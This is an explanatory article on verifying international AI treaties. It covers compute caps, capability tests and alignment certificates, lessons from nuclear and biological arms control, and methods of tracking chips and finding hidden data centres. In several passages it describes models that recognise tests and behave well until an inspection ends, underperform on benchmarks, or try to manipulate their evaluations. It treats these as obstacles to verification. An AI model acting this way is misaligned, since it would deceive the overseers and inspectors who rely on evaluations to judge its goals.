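# Verifying limits on AI compute and capability compared with verifying AI alignment

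## What a treaty inspector has to establish

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict how states, and the companies in their territory, build or use the most capable AI systems. It could cap the computing power that goes into a system, forbid systems that can do certain dangerous things, or allow only systems whose goals their overseers would accept, a property researchers call alignment. Whatever the treaty restricts, each state will want to check whether the others are complying, a process called verification. Counting computer chips is far easier than establishing what goals a machine has, and much of the argument over AI treaties is about how much that difference should matter.

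No such treaty exists as of early December 2026, though some of the people it would bind have begun to ask for slower development. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. According to Fortune (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined US legislation in November, including government power to block training and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next. In the same week, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI asked for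 shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the two men fear even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control. Governments have done less. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, according to the US treasury secretary, their presidents agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026), but neither agreement limits chips, training or models.

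### Chips, training and weights

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. The developer starts with random weights and feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, each somewhat shorter than an English word. At each step, a program compares the model's prediction of the next token with the real one and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Developers usually then set the model tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. The whole process is called a training run, and using the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than the training run, but a company with hundreds of millions of users still uses a great deal of compute on inference.

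Training and inference both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions. One such operation is one FLOP (short for floating-point operation), and the usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. A rule of thumb gives the total for the first, text-predicting stage:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens)

The 6 comes from two operations per weight to produce the guess, one multiplication and one addition, and about four more to work out the nudge. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP, a 1 with 26 zeros after it. (Some designs use only a part of the weights for each token, and then only that part counts.)

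A laptop would need millions of years to complete a training run of 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers instead use thousands of specialised chips wired together in a data centre, and people in the field call the processing power of these chips "compute". The usual reference chip is the H100, which the American firm Nvidia released in 2022. It performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in real training. At that rate, 30,000 H100s reach 10^26 FLOP in a little over three months. Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert every type into H100-equivalents.

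An inspector who comes before or during the three-month training run is looking for an industrial site, since the 30,000 chips draw about 21 megawatts, excluding cooling. An inspector who comes after the run may be looking for only a file. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fit on a pocket-sized disk.

### Three things to limit

A compute cap limits how many chips a party may hold or how many FLOP it may use in a training run. A clause might read, "No party shall conduct or permit a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP." To enforce it, inspectors have to establish how many chips a country has, where they are, and what they have been used for. The last is the hardest to establish, because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model one day and to answer customers' questions the next.

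A capability limit applies to the finished model. It might read, "No party shall deploy a model that completes more than half of the tasks in the agreed test of autonomous AI research." Inspectors need access to the model and a test that both sides accept. They also need to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. The same model can do much better with good instructions, extra software tools or a little further training, so a low score is weak evidence of compliance if the testers put little effort into elicitation.

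The third kind of clause concerns what a model is disposed to do with its abilities. Such a clause might read, "No party shall deploy a model above the agreed size without an alignment certificate," where the certificate is an official finding that the model is aligned well enough for use. To get one, the developer would probably have to submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Alignment means roughly that a model has the goals and dispositions its overseers intend or would accept, but researchers dispute the exact definition, and it is unclear whose acceptance should count when the overseers belong to rival states. An inspector under this clause has to establish how the model would behave in situations it has not yet faced, including some that nobody could safely stage.

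Negotiators can draw on more than one of the three families. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, suggests that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige them to slow down. Her examples include unusual growth in the use of compute, AI systems doing more AI research on their own, and increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations. Each example comes from a different family, and inspectors would be much more likely to read some of these signs correctly than others.

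### How much verification is enough

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, define verification as any process by which the members of an agreement can assess each other's compliance. They call the state under examination the Prover and the state examining it the Verifier; in most treaties every party is both. Some methods are unilateral, such as satellite photography and espionage, and need no permission. The rest are cooperative, meaning that the Prover gives access to its facilities or computers because it wants others to believe it. Harack and colleagues think that unilateral methods can show roughly what a country is building but are of limited use for learning what its computers calculate, so an AI treaty would have to depend heavily on cooperation.

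No inspector can prove that a country the size of China or the United States has no hidden chips. Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and asks only that cheating be detectable enough, and its consequences bad enough, that complying is the rational choice. Arms-control negotiators have long used a similar standard, under which verification is adequate if the other parties would probably discover a significant breach in time to respond.

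"That matters" lets small breaches go. A state that hides fifty H100s has broken a treaty on chips, but at the speed given above those fifty chips would need about 160 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Inspectors can afford to miss them. (Fifty thousand would be another matter.)

Detecting a violation "in time" is more demanding. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors come every month and each visit has a 30% chance of exposing a given violation. If the visits are independent, the chance that they have caught it after *n* months is 1 − 0.7^*n*. They would have a 99% chance of discovering a secret data centre that takes a year to build before it opens, but only a 51% chance of discovering a two-month secret training run before it ends. Against someone who copies a file of weights in an afternoon, monthly visits are no use. The inspectors are equally skilled in all three cases, but they have less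 time in each. Their real chances would be worse, because a trick that fools them one month will probably fool them the next.

Inspectors also accuse honest sites by mistake. The false alarm rate is the share of honest cases that a check wrongly flags. If inspectors visit 200 honest data centres every month and the false alarm rate is 2% per visit, they will make about four false accusations a month, or nearly fifty a year. Each one starts a diplomatic dispute. After a year of them, a correct accusation might not get much attention, so even a check that catches every cheat can be useless with this many false alarms.

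### Authenticity and validity

An inspector has to establish that a measurement is both authentic and valid. It is authentic if it really comes from the chips or model it is supposed to describe. Even an authentic measurement is valid only if people can use it to learn what they want to know about the danger.

Suppose an inspector visits a warehouse to find out whether its cold room keeps vaccines below 8 °C. The manager hands over a reading of 5 °C from an accurate, sealed thermometer, with a label that truthfully says the thermometer hangs in the office next door. The reading is authentic, but it is from the wrong room. If the manager had instead hung the thermometer among the vaccines and reported last week's figure as the current one, the inspector would have a fraudulent reading from the right room.

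For compute, authenticity means that a usage log comes from the chips in question and covers all of them for every hour. Compute is a less valid measure of danger than it looks, because it matters only insofar as more of it has tended to produce more capable models. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less compute, known as algorithmic progress. A cap that excludes every dangerous model today could therefore let one through in a few years, even if every log is accurate and every chip is accounted for.

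An inspector who tests a model must establish that the weights being tested are the ones the company actually runs. A program can compute a short cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file, and the fingerprint changes if anyone alters a single weight. The inspector still needs a way to take that fingerprint on the machine running the model, which raises problems of access and secure hardware similar to those with usage logs. Checking authenticity therefore involves much of the same engineering for all three kinds of treaty.

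Capability tests and alignment tests have much less in common when it comes to validity. A capability test can mislead because the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly, which a better-equipped team may be able to fix. Inspectors testing alignment have to deal with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model with unacceptable goals and enough of this ability could behave perfectly throughout the inspection. The record of its good behaviour would be authentic, but seals and fingerprints would not make it any more informative about the model's goals.

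### The case for checking compute

The best-known official statement on these problems is *Verification of Frontier AI*, a six-page brief of June 2025 by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of scientists who advise the United Nations. According to its disclaimer, the brief gives the Board's own assessment and not the UN's position. It begins by conceding that many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that built them. This matters for any alignment clause because an inspector cannot get information from a developer that the developer does not have. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, cannot yet reliably verify a model's inner workings to another party.

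The Board finds compute more promising, and gives five reasons.

- **Necessary.** Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of it. The compute that goes into the largest training runs had doubled about every six months for a decade, which works out at a factor of roughly a million.
- **Detectable.** The chips sit in large clusters and data centres, which are easier to monitor than data or algorithms.
- **Excludable.** A state can withhold a chip from someone. It cannot easily withhold an idea or a dataset once copies are in circulation.
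- **Quantifiable.** Inspectors can measure operations per second, memory and the connections between machines, so a rule can contain a number.
- **Concentrated.** Few companies have the means to develop such models, and one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Four of these five are reasons why compute is easy to find, count or withhold. Only the first connects compute with danger, and algorithmic progress weakens that connection. The concentration of the supply chain may not last either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026, as AsiaOne reported, that China was placing few orders for the Nvidia chips it may legally buy because it is trying to build its own supply. He added that China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, a treaty could no longer rely on a single chokepoint in the supply chain, though it could still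 rely on the large size of data centers.

The Board also recognizes that checking compute between rivals is difficult. The hardware would have to detect tampering, both sides would have to confirm that it contained no back doors, and a developer could still evade some checks by renting machines in another country. Experts disagree widely about whether verification devices built into the hardware could ever satisfy hostile states. The Board reports estimates ranging from feasible in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

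Harack and colleagues are closer to the optimists. They rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: developers can spread a training run over many small sites with little loss, algorithmic progress is fast, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and the treaty has to cover that work.

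## Writing a rule that can be checked

Almost any government could sign a treaty banning "dangerous AI", because nobody could ever show that the government had broken it. Drafters have to replace the goal with a claim that an inspector can find true or false. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes this as turning governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims".

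*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) gives an example for the United States and China. Each state would declare in advance any training run above a specified amount of computation on a specified set of chips, and could carry it out only under monitoring. A single undeclared run above that amount would be a breach. The two governments would still have to agree on the amount and the list of chips, but after that the subject of any dispute would be clear.

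The drawback is that the rule no longer mentions danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has the same drawback. It is meant to stop anyone from building AI far beyond human ability too soon, but its limits on training are FLOP thresholds, which inspectors would check by tracking chips. Whether this is a good trade-off depends on how closely training compute tracks the capability the agreement is meant to prevent. American and Soviet negotiators had to make similar trade-offs in the 1960s and 1970s, with mixed results.

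### Three inspections or seven

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in the late 1950s. Each side could detect the other's explosions in the air, under water or in space without entering its territory. Underground explosions were harder to identify because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes. The Americans therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors each year. Soviet negotiators replied that instruments outside the Soviet Union were enough.

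After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession. In April 1963 the Americans and British asked for seven, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (1968). Khrushchev regarded anything above three as spying. According to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Soviets also believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten, in conversations without an interpreter.

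Daley points out that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much doubt a government should accept, and did not come from seismology. In 1965 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency estimated that, thanks to better science, three inspections would detect as much as seven would have in 1963, but by then the Soviet offer was gone. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any small number of inspections would help, because if instruments missed a test altogether, nobody would know where to send the inspectors.

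When talks resumed in July 1963, Khrushchev refused all inspections. The negotiators dropped underground tests from the proposed ban, which removed the need for inspectors, and finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty banned the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It reduced radioactive fallout but did not stop the development of new warheads. The month the treaty was signed, American officials began preparing a series of larger underground tests. Underground testing increased, according to EBSCO's reference article on the treaty.

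### Launchers and warheads

The next big agreement, SALT I of 1972, dealt with the missiles themselves. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I* describes intensive research into ways of verifying an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines, so the two sides capped launchers, meaning the silos and submarine tubes from which missiles are fired. The United States was allowed 1,054 silos for its intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618.

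Satellites could not see how many warheads a missile carried inside its silo. This mattered because engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, and SALT I did not limit the number of warheads. The United States eventually had 550 Minuteman III missiles in silos, with three warheads each, for a total of 1,650. Its submarines carried 320 Poseidon missiles with nine or ten warheads each. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a limit of 5,000 ballistic missile warheads for each side. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal 1982), a study for Congress, put the level at the time at about 7,500. *SALT II*, a chapter of the U.S. Defense Department's official history, concludes that the SALT agreements "exacerbated" the arms race because they capped launchers while leaving both sides free to add warheads and improve accuracy.

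Lowenthal attributes the choice of launchers only "in part" to the limits of satellite monitoring. The United States was about five years ahead in multiple warheads, which it had tested before the talks opened, and the encyclopedia article *SALT Treaties* gives this lead as the reason the negotiators did not limit them. The Americans had also accepted a lower launcher ceiling partly because they had more warheads. They might have refused a limit on warheads even if satellites could have counted the warheads inside silos.

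SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never ratified, dealt with the hidden warheads through a counting rule. It counted every missile as carrying the largest number of warheads its type had carried in tests. Observers could watch those tests from outside, and a new missile needs 20 to 30 test flights before its owner can rely on it. The rule was crude, though. Minuteman III had flown with seven warheads, so a strict count would have given the Americans 3,850 warheads instead of the actual 1,650, and a reason to load four more on each missile.

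A capability limit could use the same approach and credit a model with the highest score any tester has obtained from it. But an AI developer can test a model privately as many times as it likes, and other countries have no equivalent of radar to detect those tests.

### The blank space in the treaty

Two years after SALT I, the superpowers took up underground nuclear tests again, this time limiting the size of the explosions instead of banning them. Timerbaev (2007), one of the Soviet negotiators, recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the Soviet agencies responsible for the weapons first wanted a sliding scale, with one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a thousand kilotons.) One of several reasons he gives for dropping the idea is that it would have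 required much more monitoring than Moscow would accept.

The delegations printed the treaty with a blank space for the limit. According to an American official, whose account Timerbaev thinks is fairly reliable, the US military wanted 600 kilotons, but Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's chief foreign policy adviser, thought this was too high. Kissinger and the Soviet foreign minister agreed on 200, but Kissinger then had Nixon propose 150 at the Moscow summit. The Soviet leaders discussed it privately and accepted. Neither country was giving up much, because both had essentially finished developing their largest warheads.

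Tests of this size were easy to detect but hard to measure. Analysts estimated the yield from the strength of the seismic waves, using a formula based largely on explosions in Nevada. The hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the cold, solid rock beneath the main Soviet test site transmits it strongly, so the same bomb looked bigger in the Soviet Union. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Evernden and Marsh (1987) blamed false claims of Soviet cheating on the failure to correct for geology. By then, the Reagan administration had officially found a "likely violation".

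Yield estimates still had random error after analysts corrected for the rock. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for Congress, gives the usual uncertainty as a factor of two, meaning that the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate in 95 cases out of 100. With random error, a country that tests at exactly the limit will appear to break it about half the time. About ten of more than 200 Soviet tests seemed to exceed the 150-kiloton limit, and so did about as many American tests when analysts applied the same methods to them.

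Suppose the legal limit for a test is 150 kilotons, and a government wants no more than a 2.5% chance of falsely accusing a country that tests at exactly that limit. If its measurements are uncertain by a factor of two, it has to ignore every reading below 300 kilotons. Assuming the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it will then catch a real 250-kiloton test only about 30% of the time. If the uncertainty falls to a factor of 1.3, it can make an accusation at 195 kilotons and will catch the same test about 97% of the time. More accurate measurements therefore bring the limit the government can enforce closer to the legal limit.

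The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a factor of 1.3 was achievable. One method was to lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushed it. New rules signed in 1990 allowed such measurements for tests above 50 kilotons and on-site inspection above 35. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) explains that these low thresholds made cheating harder. To avoid inspection, a cheating country now had to make a huge explosion look smaller than 35 kilotons, whereas making it look close to 150 would previously have been enough. A compute treaty could likewise require developers to report training runs well below the size it forbids.

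The Senate committee was confident that the Soviets had committed no major violation, but it could not rule out a few slight ones. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty was ratified in December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon signed it.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but provided no routine inspections. Kissinger explained why to Nixon in 1971, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Inspection could not work without being "extraordinarily intrusive" for both sides, so states that suspected a violation would have to complain to the United Nations. Every American agency considered this "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". It now seems doubtful that being the only attainable system made it adequate,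 but Kissinger had other arguments. Biological weapons seemed to be of questionable military use, and the United States had already renounced its own, so it stood to gain by binding everyone else.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them under a nominally civilian organisation. In October 1989 the director of one facility defected to Britain. American and British officials then raised the matter with Soviet leaders as many as fifteen times in little over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, but Russia admitted it in 1992.

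Inspectors might not have prevented this. Leitenberg thinks the British draft of the convention included on-site verification and that the superpowers removed it, but according to Kissinger's memo, written during the negotiations, neither the British nor the Soviet draft included any. Either way, a Soviet government planning to cheat would probably have refused to sign anything with effective inspections. Russia agreed in 1992 to open its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996.

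The ban's wording would also have been hard for inspectors to apply. The convention lets states keep germs and toxins for vaccines, protection and other peaceful purposes. A factory that can grow a vaccine strain can often grow a weapon, so an inspector would have had to judge what the factory was for. Of the four agreements, the convention comes closest to a rule about an AI model's goals.

### A checklist

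Four famous cases cannot establish a general law, especially when the parties had so many other motives. They do suggest what makes a quantity easy or hard to check. Ideally:

1. It leaves physical traces. Satellites could see a silo, but not the number of warheads inside.
2. It has an agreed unit. Both sides accepted the kiloton, then spent more than a decade disputing how to convert tremors into kilotons.
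3. It does not change because someone inspects it. A silo is the same when a satellite passes over, while a weapons laboratory can spend the day of a visit making vaccines.
4. It is costly to hide. The Senate committee estimated that muffling a 300-kiloton explosion in a giant cavern would take years and hundreds of millions of dollars.
5. It stays true after the inspection. A silo that its owner has blown up and filled with dirt will not be back in service next week. Warheads are different: Lowenthal warned that doubts would remain unless inspectors counted them again and again.
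6. Inspectors can check it without learning much else. Khrushchev's fear of spies helped to sink the inspections of 1963, and AI developers have secrets of their own.

The table applies the list to three things an AI treaty might limit: the total FLOP of a training run, the score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme), and the property that "the model is aligned". The answers are judgments about methods as of late 2026.

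| | Training FLOP | Benchmark score | "The model is aligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves physical traces | Yes, during the run: thousands of chips draw power for weeks or months. | Few: the model is a file, and a test needs little equipment. | None that anyone can yet read reliably. |
| Has an agreed unit | Nearly: parties must settle which operations count and where one run ends. | Yes, once they fix the tasks, tools and marking. | No: researchers dispute the definition, and there is no scale. |
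| Does not change because someone inspects it | Yes: watching a chip does not alter how many operations it performs. | Not reliably: a developer can train for the test, or a model can underperform. | No: a model that recognises a test can behave well until it ends. |
| Is costly to hide | Yes for a big run in one place, less so if a developer splits it among small sites. | No: a developer can submit a weaker model and keep the better one. | Possibly not: good behaviour under observation may cost a badly disposed model little. |
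| Stays true after the inspection | Mostly: the past total is fixed, and further training adds to it. | No: better instructions, new tools or a little more training can raise it. | Unknown: more training or an unfamiliar situation may change the behaviour. |
| Exposes little else | Partly: the total reveals little, but the records behind it may reveal methods. | Partly: testers can use a model without seeing its weights, but they learn what it can do. | Probably not: a serious examination would need the weights and training records. |

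Training FLOP does best, though it isn't perfect in any column. The benchmark score, like the warhead count, is closer to what people fear than the number of chips or launchers. Both are easy to quantify but also easy to change without being detected. Alignment fails before inspection begins, because the parties cannot yet write down what an inspector should measure. Better science could improve some of these entries, as it did for seismology between 1963 and 1965, but an agreed definition of alignment might have to come from negotiation as well as research.

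Passing the list shows only that inspectors can check a rule. For instance, a treaty could cap the total roof area of data centres. Satellites could measure it in square metres, a secret roof would be hard to hide, and the photographs would reveal very little about anyone's models. Roof area would score better than training FLOP on almost every line of the table. But it would be a nearly useless limit, because developers could put faster chips under the same roofs, much as the superpowers put more warheads on the same missiles. Training FLOP is a much better proxy for danger, but it also becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

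A rule can also do badly on the list and still be worth having. An American paper in the CIA's archive, also titled *SALT II*, contains the sentence "Verification has no intrinsic value outside the value of SALT itself." The Office of Technology Assessment reasoned similarly about a ban on all nuclear tests. It accepted that some very small explosions would always escape detection, but held that the ban could still be in the national interest if its benefits outweighed what a cheat might gain from undetected tests.

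## Counting chips and data centres

Inspectors can apply a cap on training FLOP only to chips they know about, so a compute treaty has to start with an inventory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* shows what an inventory would involve. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published this complete draft treaty, with commentary, in November 2025. MIRI wants a long halt to the development of more capable AI, so the draft is strict.

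The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Nobody may keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Two groups of chips count as one if a link faster than 25 gigabits per second joins them, or if their owner uses them together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so this rule would affect few hobbyists. The training limit would be more restrictive, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times what the draft allows. Further articles restrict research into better training methods, which would otherwise let developers train more capable models within these limits.

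### How many chips can go missing

An H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so the length of a secret run is easy to work out:

time in seconds = total FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^14 × number of chips)

Sixteen chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why the draft can leave groups of that size alone. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes less idle time and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. Five thousand hidden chips would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six days. If the cap were 10^26 FLOP, they would need about 580 days to exceed it, and inspectors would have that long to find them.

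Negotiators have not settled on a cap, and neither have the people who write proposals for them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list four proposals whose bans start anywhere between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. The choice makes a great difference to how carefully inspectors have to count:

| Training cap | Time 5,000 hidden H100s would need | Hidden H100s that could reach the cap in a year |
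|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 6 days | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 58 days | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 580 days | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 16 years | 80,000 |

A lower cap prohibits more models that might be dangerous, but it also makes each missing chip matter more. Inspectors could tolerate missing fifty hidden H100s under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, but the same chips could exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP in about nineteen months.

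### From the factory to the rack

The count starts at the factory, where chips are most concentrated. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that fewer than 20 plants make leading AI chips. Only three firms make the fast memory these chips need, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, and a single company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could check a factory's reported chip output against its memory deliveries. If it received enough memory for 100,000 chips but reported making 80,000, they could ask about the difference. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip through packaging, testing and assembly until it reached a declared data centre. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

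National declarations have to cover existing chips, which number about 20 million by the count Koopmanschap and Barten use. Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of locations, types, quantities and, where possible, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that a country could not explain missing chips by claiming they had broken.

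Inspectors can then calculate how many chips are missing by taking the number the factories have made and subtracting those destroyed and those declared. If the production records for 20 million chips are wrong by just 1%, the error is 200,000 chips, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. Outside researchers' counts are much less accurate. They have traced about 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for even after more work. Governments should do better, since they can demand sales records and question the technicians who install the machines.

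Site visits come next. Suppose a company declares 10,000 chips, then secretly moves 1,000 of them elsewhere and leaves empty cases behind. An inspector who checks 44 serial numbers at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one empty case. If only ten chips are missing, the inspector would have to check about 3,700 for the same chance, but ten chips hardly matter. Sampling cannot detect chips that were never on the register.

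Chips can also be moved once inspectors leave, so Scher and Thiergart would add cameras that watch the racks and controls on what enters or leaves the site. Seals can show whether anyone has opened a case. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does similar work at nuclear sites, uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Scher and Thiergart think countries could begin this low-tech version of chip tracking soon, because it needs no new inventions. But each government would have to let foreigners install cameras in some of its most valuable buildings. Scher and Thiergart advise keeping AI chips out of sensitive military facilities, where this access would be hardest to arrange.

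### Location checks

Chips could take over some of this work. In a location check, a server at a known site sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives ten milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer.

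The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies. Someone who extracts the key can put it in another device near the server and then move the chip anywhere. The H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand an attack by a major state's engineers. They expect better-protected chips to take at least two years to develop. A tamper-proof module fitted beside an existing chip might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Technicians would first need to know where the chip was to install the module.

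Inspectors can also learn from a failed check. If 5,000 chips in one data centre stop responding on the same afternoon, inspectors know where to go first, although they do not know where the chips went. Legislators in the United States have proposed a Chip Security Act that would require location checks on advanced American AI chips, as AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* explains. The Act aims to prevent smuggling and would not cover chips that Huawei makes in China.

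### Chips before buildings

Scher and Thiergart advise against skipping the paperwork and relying on searches for data centres, even though these are large, hot and expensive. A state that wants to hide 100,000 H100s can spread them across 20 sites of 5,000 chips each. Each site will draw only about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes.

The sites can still work on one model through distributed training, in which each site trains its own copy for a while and then shares its changes with the others. This wastes some computation. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a 30% higher cost, which would not deter a government that had decided to break a treaty.

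Inspectors who searched for buildings would also usually find the wrong ones. More than 80% of the electricity data centres used in 2024 went to work other than AI, and some data centres run classified government networks that any state would be reluctant to open to a rival. Inspectors who got inside would still have to look for AI chips.

Their advice works best for chips that have not been made yet. Inspectors can follow a new chip from the factory, but a chip that changed hands twice in 2024 may have left no usable trail, so they may still have to search for the building that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this search does not grow over time. If inspectors control production, no new chips can be added to the hidden stock after the treaty starts, and the chips already in it will age.

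### Searching for hidden sites

Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, but it can be recognised by its row of cooling towers, which would normally serve a building many times larger. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of cooling units as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

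The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from a single image classifier, which found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a cheat could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or put the data centre inside a power plant. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the upper end of that range could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a month.

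Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites, at least in a country whose meters the inspectors trust. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Few honest businesses use power this steadily. Only six of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts did. If that share held for all of the roughly 492,000 American commercial buildings of that size, a check for steady use would flag about 3,700 honest ones. A model of the national building stock suggests it would flag fewer than ten. Inspectors could visit every flagged building in either case.

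Utilities have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, by Parshall's estimate, each using about as much power as 16 H100s. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the total on its customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. That was an excellent result for a power company, but a similar shortfall would be a serious problem for a treaty that a handful of sites could break.

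A careful cheat would put the chips behind the meter of a factory or hospital that already uses far more power. Parshall counts about 235,000 places in the United States that could hide 16 chips this way, and asks how many of them inspectors would have to visit at random. The chance of success follows a simple formula:

chance of finding at least one hidden site = 1 − (1 − share of candidate places visited)^(number of hidden sites)

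To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in two years, a cheat would need about 130 such sites. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they visited about 2,650 places a year. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the cheat would need only 13 sites and inspectors would need to make 24,000 visits a year, not far short of the 30,000 that the US workplace-safety agency carries out. Parshall's table stops there, but MIRI's cap is ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP. At Parshall's assumed chip speed, two sites would be enough to break that cap within two years, and the same formula gives about 91,000 visits a year. Inspectors would then be visiting most of the candidate sites rather than a small random sample.

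These numbers depend on three assumptions: an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips, the cheat buys power from the grid, and the meter data have not been falsified. A government looking for a rogue company could reasonably make the last assumption, but a government checking on a rival state could not, because a state that hides a data centre can also falsify its own power company's records.

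The draft's limit on memory makes large distributed runs harder. Each site has to hold a complete copy of the model, and an unregistered site may have no more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, so a cheat has to train a smaller model for longer. Parshall finds that the limit raises the number of 16-chip sites needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP from about 1,300 to 34,000, but makes almost no difference for a run of 10^25.

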